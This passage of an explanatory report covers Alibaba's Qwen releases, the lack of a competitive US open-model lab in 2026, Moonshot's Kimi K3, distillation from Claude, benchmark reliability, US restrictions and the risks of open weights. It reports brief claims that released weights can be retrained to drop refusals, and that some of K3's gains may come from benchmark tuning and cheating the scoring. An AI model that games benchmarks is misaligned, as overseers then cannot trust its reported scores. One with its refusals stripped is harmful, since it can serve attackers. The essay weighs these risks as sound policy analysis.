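| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 29 April 2025 |
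| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 16 February 2026 |
| Qwen3.6 | 35 billion | 3 billion | 16 April 2026 |
| Qwen3.7 | none | – | – |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 12 August 2026 |
| Qwen4 | 35 billion | 3 billion | 4 December 2026 |

For several months the pessimists seemed to be right. The largest open Qwen3.6 model was less than a tenth the size of the largest open Qwen3.5 model, and Qwen's log lists no open releases between 22 April and 12 August. Alibaba sold its top models, Qwen3.6-Max and Qwen3.7-Max, only through its own service, according to *Qwen 3.8*, a page on a personal website. Alibaba had kept its Max models closed while Lin was there too, but after he left it also stopped publishing models of the next size down, such as Qwen3.5's 122-billion and 397-billion versions.

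Alibaba then changed course and released the weights of a Max model for the first time. On 20 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model* that the company had previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model and ranked it behind only Anthropic's Fable 5, without showing benchmarks or weights. At the full launch on 3 August, Alibaba promised to release the weights the following week, according to Quartz (2026). It published them on 12 August.

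The open version handles only text, while the one Alibaba sells also reads images and video. The open version also does not support the full million-token input, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* noted, and it is expensive to run. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.2 terabytes, which would fill fifteen 80-gigabyte chips, and each token needs almost three times as much computation as in Kimi K2. Most developers will get more use out of Qwen3.8-27B, which came out two days later and which Willison has run on his laptop.

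On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters like its open predecessor, but kept the weights closed. Stan contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8 was the only earlier Max model with open weights. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that on 4 December the company published a small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, under Apache 2.0. Alibaba has returned to its older practice of selling access to its best model and giving away smaller ones, so a company like Hyperbolic can still offer Qwen models, but not the best one.

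Jin's phrase fits the team he had worked with, which lost several of its leaders within weeks. It fits Qwen's openness much less well, since Alibaba published its largest open model five months after Lin left. It is harder to tell how much Lin's departure hurt the quality of the models. Qwen3.8 builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5, which Lin's team designed, so Lin deserves some of the credit for its success.

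Qwen4 is a better test of the team without him, and the early results are mixed. Alibaba's own charts, which Stan cited, show Qwen4-Max narrowly beating Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a coding test, by 75.7 to 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Qwen was facing stronger competition among small models even before Qwen4 came out. According to notes published by the podcast PodRocket, Google's Gemma 4 models matched or beat Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 at every comparable size, after years in which Qwen had been the default choice.

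## Why the United States lacked a competitive open lab, May 2026

Around 10 May 2026, Jin posted that the United States had no truly competitive open-source lab, and that money and chips were not the obstacle. The first claim is fairly easy to check against that month's American open models, but the second is about causes, which other writers have explained quite differently.

### American open models in May 2026

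OpenAI's gpt-oss was nine months old by May 2026, and even when it was new, Artificial Analysis had ranked it behind DeepSeek R1 and a Qwen model. OraCore's opinion article *Chinese Open-Source AI Models Now Set the Pace* reports that Chinese companies had eight of the top ten open models on Artificial Analysis's index in mid-2026. That ranking probably dates from within weeks of Jin's post, because the article names GLM-5.1 among the leaders but not GLM-5.2, which came out in June.

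The other main American candidates were Nvidia's Nemotron and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Both are more open than Kimi or Qwen, so the United States was ahead if "open source" includes the training data. Neither lab was near the top in Jin's looser sense. In July, Nathan Lambert, who had worked on OLMo, ranked eight leading labs in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* and included neither Nvidia nor the Allen Institute. He marked only two models as open-weight, Moonshot's K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both of them Chinese.

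By then the American start-up Thinking Machines had released its first model, Inkling, which Lambert called strong but not in the same class as K3. Jin's first claim was right in May and still looked right two months later.

### Money, chips and incentives

American companies had the resources. Lambert wrote that Chinese labs had raised orders of magnitude less capital, yet he ranked Moonshot above Google and Meta. He once joked to Moonshot's researchers that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-class chips, and the number shocked them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Kimi K2* quotes a commentator known as Teortaxes, who argued in July 2025 that dozens of Western companies could in theory have built K2, since Moonshot had about 200 people and a modest budget for chips.

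But a country can have plenty of money and chips while its open labs have little of either. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House before joining OpenAI, recalled in comments in Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* that people had lobbied him for a federal data center costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups would have trained models there at a subsidy and then given them away. The lobbyists evidently thought chips were the obstacle, though people seeking a subsidy have a reason to say so.

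Mowshowitz had explained in *Kimi K2* why private investors put their money elsewhere. An American team that could build a cheap, strong open model would get a higher valuation for doing something else. The model would earn little, since profit margins on such models are usually zero and a top lab could overtake it at any time. The engineers would have better offers from other companies. Even a team that came close to building one would probably do better selling to a larger company that wanted its staff. He thought that in China, national prestige and government encouragement give teams strong reasons to build open models.

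Mowshowitz's argument is compatible with Jin's claim that the United States had enough money and chips. It also explains why an open lab might still struggle to get them, since investors expect a return. The argument applies better to start-ups than to Nvidia, which can profit from a model it gives away because it sells more chips when people run their own models. Nvidia had the money, the chips and the incentive, but Nemotron still was not among the leaders.

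Ball argued that Chinese companies open their models partly out of conviction and partly because they are behind, since very few people would pay for a second-best model from China. He also thought that China lacked the chips to serve customers. Moonshot ran short of them in July 2026, when it stopped taking new subscriptions within days of launching K3. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware, so it can spread well beyond Moonshot's capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell the best models and have far more computing power to serve them, so they have much less to gain from publishing theirs.

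If Ball is right, Chinese labs should become less open as they catch up. So far the evidence is mixed. In October 2026 Moonshot promised to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro, its strongest model yet, but in November Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed.

Lambert visited Moonshot and was struck by its culture, which he thought gave researchers unusual freedom. He argued in *Kimi K3* that individual skill and motivation still matter a great deal in a field that depends heavily on scale. He also suggested that the Chinese labs were efficient partly because they had fewer customers to serve, so they could use more of their chips for training, and because catching up costs less than inventing the next big method.

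Culture may explain why Moonshot did better than other Chinese labs, but it is a weaker explanation for a difference between China and the United States. Catching up should also have been cheap for an American open lab, yet nobody paid for one. Mowshowitz's account of incentives explains this better than the other accounts do, although Nvidia is hard to fit into it.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, about two months after Jin's post, and published the weights later that month. Lambert called it clearly the strongest open model ever released. K3 came second on the Vals AI index and third on Artificial Analysis's, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot said K3 trailed those two models overall.

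K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters and uses 16 of 896 experts for each token. From this Mowshowitz estimated the number of active parameters:

2.8 trillion × 16 / 896 = 50 billion

That is probably too low, because it leaves out the attention layers and everything else that every token passes through. Le Fil IA's *Kimi 3.1 Pro (104B actifs, 2,8T au total)* (2026) gives 104 billion active parameters for K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training K3 further. If K3 has the same number, it needs about three times as much computation per token as K2.

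The price rose even more. Moonshot launched K2 at $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and K3 at $3 and $15. K3 was only modestly cheaper than Claude Opus or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it did not offer developers the huge savings many associate with Chinese models.

Moonshot says in *Kimi K3开放日*, a statement on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much intelligence as its predecessor from the same computing power. One reason is a new kind of attention layer, closely related to the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3-Next. Lambert pointed out that academic researchers had done much of the work behind these layers and that he had used Gated DeltaNet in an OLMo model. American open labs therefore had access to similar ideas, so a lack of know-how can't explain much of the shortage.

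### The most-used models

K3 strengthened the Chinese lead in the quality of open models. Most of the figures on usage, as opposed to quality, come from OpenRouter. Four of the six most-used models there in April 2026 were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. By May, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of all tokens on OpenRouter, according to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing.

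This is a share of text, and the share of spending could be much smaller. Suppose a token from a Chinese model cost a quarter as much as one from any other model. For every 100 tokens, customers would spend 61 units of money on Chinese models and 39 × 4 = 156 on the rest:

61 / (61 + 156) = 28%

OpenRouter's figures also leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Hugging Face downloads, where Alibaba has a large lead, are an imperfect measure too. Both measures support the claim that developers who choose open models mostly choose Chinese ones, but they don't show that Chinese models lead the whole market.

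### How far behind the closed frontier

People usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the earliest closed model that did as well as the new open one and count the time between the two releases. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model best known for its hacking ability, on 7 April 2026. K3 was still clearly behind it 100 days later, so Mowshowitz estimated that the gap was at least three months. He also collected most of the other estimates in the table.

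| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, before K3 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | Open and closed models on narrow hacking tasks |
| Lambert, July 2026 | 3 to 5 months | Overall performance, mainly on benchmarks |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Overall ability, allowing for flattering benchmarks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, unofficial early result | 6 months | K3's combined score on many benchmarks |
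| Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researcher | About 8 months | Quality of K3's pre-training |

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Greenblatt judged K3's pre-training by how well the model does mathematics without writing out its reasoning. Later training can hide a weakness in pre-training, which helps explain why his figure is the longest. The UK institute also found that open models did relatively worse on long tasks. In one simulated multi-step attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

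K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on 23 October, seemed to narrow the gap further. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. Le Fil IA also lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 56, so it ranks K3.1 Pro fourth. It puts the gap at one month. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected the model to become the top open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights. He also reported allegations about paid influencers, which make online praise for the launch less reliable than the test scores.

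One month is a best case. Mowshowitz pointed out that Chinese labs look closest to the frontier when they release a model, then seem to fall further behind each day until the next release. Arena's coding rankings show how fast this can happen. K3 ranked first for front-end coding in July, but the stronger K3.1 Pro entered the web-development ranking in eighth place in October. Anthropic and OpenAI then released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so K3.1 Pro's launch scores don't measure how it compares with the best closed models now.

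### Distillation

Critics have raised several objections to the case for Chinese open models, mostly in arguments with one another rather than with Jin. Jin does not seem to have answered them publicly.

One explanation is that Chinese labs copy American models through distillation. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this by holding over 16 million conversations with Claude through more than 24,000 fake accounts, according to a summary in Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory*. After Kimi K3 came out, one user reported that it identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. Another tester found that K3, like Claude, rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when the question was about investing in Anthropic. K3 could have picked up some of these habits from Claude's writing on the public web, but together with the fake accounts they make some distillation very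 likely.

How much distillation helped is less clear. Lambert thought it made a relatively small contribution at most, and Ball said it could not explain away K3's performance. Mowshowitz thought it clearly explained some of that performance but nowhere near all of it. He quoted a guess by Gavin Leech that 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from distilling Claude. None of the three thinks copying was the main reason for K3's success, which is significant because they disagree about much else.

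Distillation might still explain a little of the American shortage. It makes catching up cheaper, but an American lab that used thousands of fake accounts to do it would probably be sued at home. Chinese labs may therefore have had an advantage that American open labs could not match with more money or chips.

In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill to restrict the practice. In *Eight Days in China*, White objected that American companies were adopting the resulting open models. He thought the restrictions would hurt American researchers and developers at least as much as Chinese labs.

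### Benchmarks and hacking ability

Moonshot ran all of K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, which lets the model write far more before it answers. K3 came third on Lech Mazur's word-puzzle test with 95.8, but it cost more to run than Fable. Leech guessed that 25% of K3's unusual gains came from tuning for benchmarks and another 20% from cheating or exploiting flaws in the scoring.

Early users mostly found K3 good but a little worse than its benchmark scores. Petr Baudis gave it two programming tasks he had already given Fable, and found the results acceptable but with serious deficiencies by comparison. Eleanor Berger disagreed and called it the first Chinese model that belonged where the benchmarks placed it. Ball tried it on coding and judged it as good as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. That implies a gap of roughly four to six months, close to benchmark estimates,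 so the scores were probably not very misleading for programming.

Hacking was a clearer weakness. A security researcher who posts as s1r1us found that K3 did worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of the researcher's own tests. K3 did better on a private test run by Malte Ubl, where it was about level with GPT-5.5 but a tier below GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz was interested in the possible explanation that Fable refuses hacking tasks, so labs have nothing to distill from it. The weakness may not have lasted, since Franzen's VentureBeat article lists software security among K3.1 Pro's strengths.

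### Restrictions on Chinese models

Some American organizations can't use Chinese models, no matter how good they are. Ball said that several federal departments, NASA and Congress had blocked their employees from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war, replied that Congress had restricted only some uses of DeepSeek's models and had allowed waivers. Ball expected the administration to go further by having agencies issue vague warnings about Chinese models, which would be enough to scare off banks and other regulated companies.

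According to an Axios report that Lambert quoted, the White House had already discussed a tougher measure, an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation stopped it. The order would have been very costly for inference providers like Hyperbolic, which can't inspect the training data. Mowshowitz, who worries much more than Lambert about open models, also opposed it, because he thought it would only drive business to competitors.

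The restrictions make the shortage Jin described more serious. A bank that gives up Kimi for legal reasons has to either use a weaker American open model or pay for a closed one and lose control over where the model runs.

### Risks of releasing the weights

Altman's warning that released weights can't be recalled also applies to K3, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy said it would be trivial to turn K3 into a malicious coding agent. Early users reported that K3 had no safeguards for biology. It also beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgment in computational biology.

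Mowshowitz put the chance that people would regret K3's release at about 10%, and the chance that it was a rather serious mistake at about 2%. He was much more worried about an open model as capable as Mythos, which he thought could carry out attacks by itself and at scale. Lambert believed even publishing Mythos would have done relatively minor harm in July 2026. But he agreed later models would be more dangerous, and he wanted the best ones to stay closed for several months before similar open models appeared. He thought governments could not effectively ban open weights and should use those months to test models and prepare.

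The two therefore agree that a delay is useful, and a shorter gap between open and closed models leaves less time to prepare. Mowshowitz expected an open model to reach Mythos's level by the end of 2026 unless the Chinese government stepped in. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index, which makes that forecast look plausible, but such an index is a poor measure of the ability to attack computer systems without human help.
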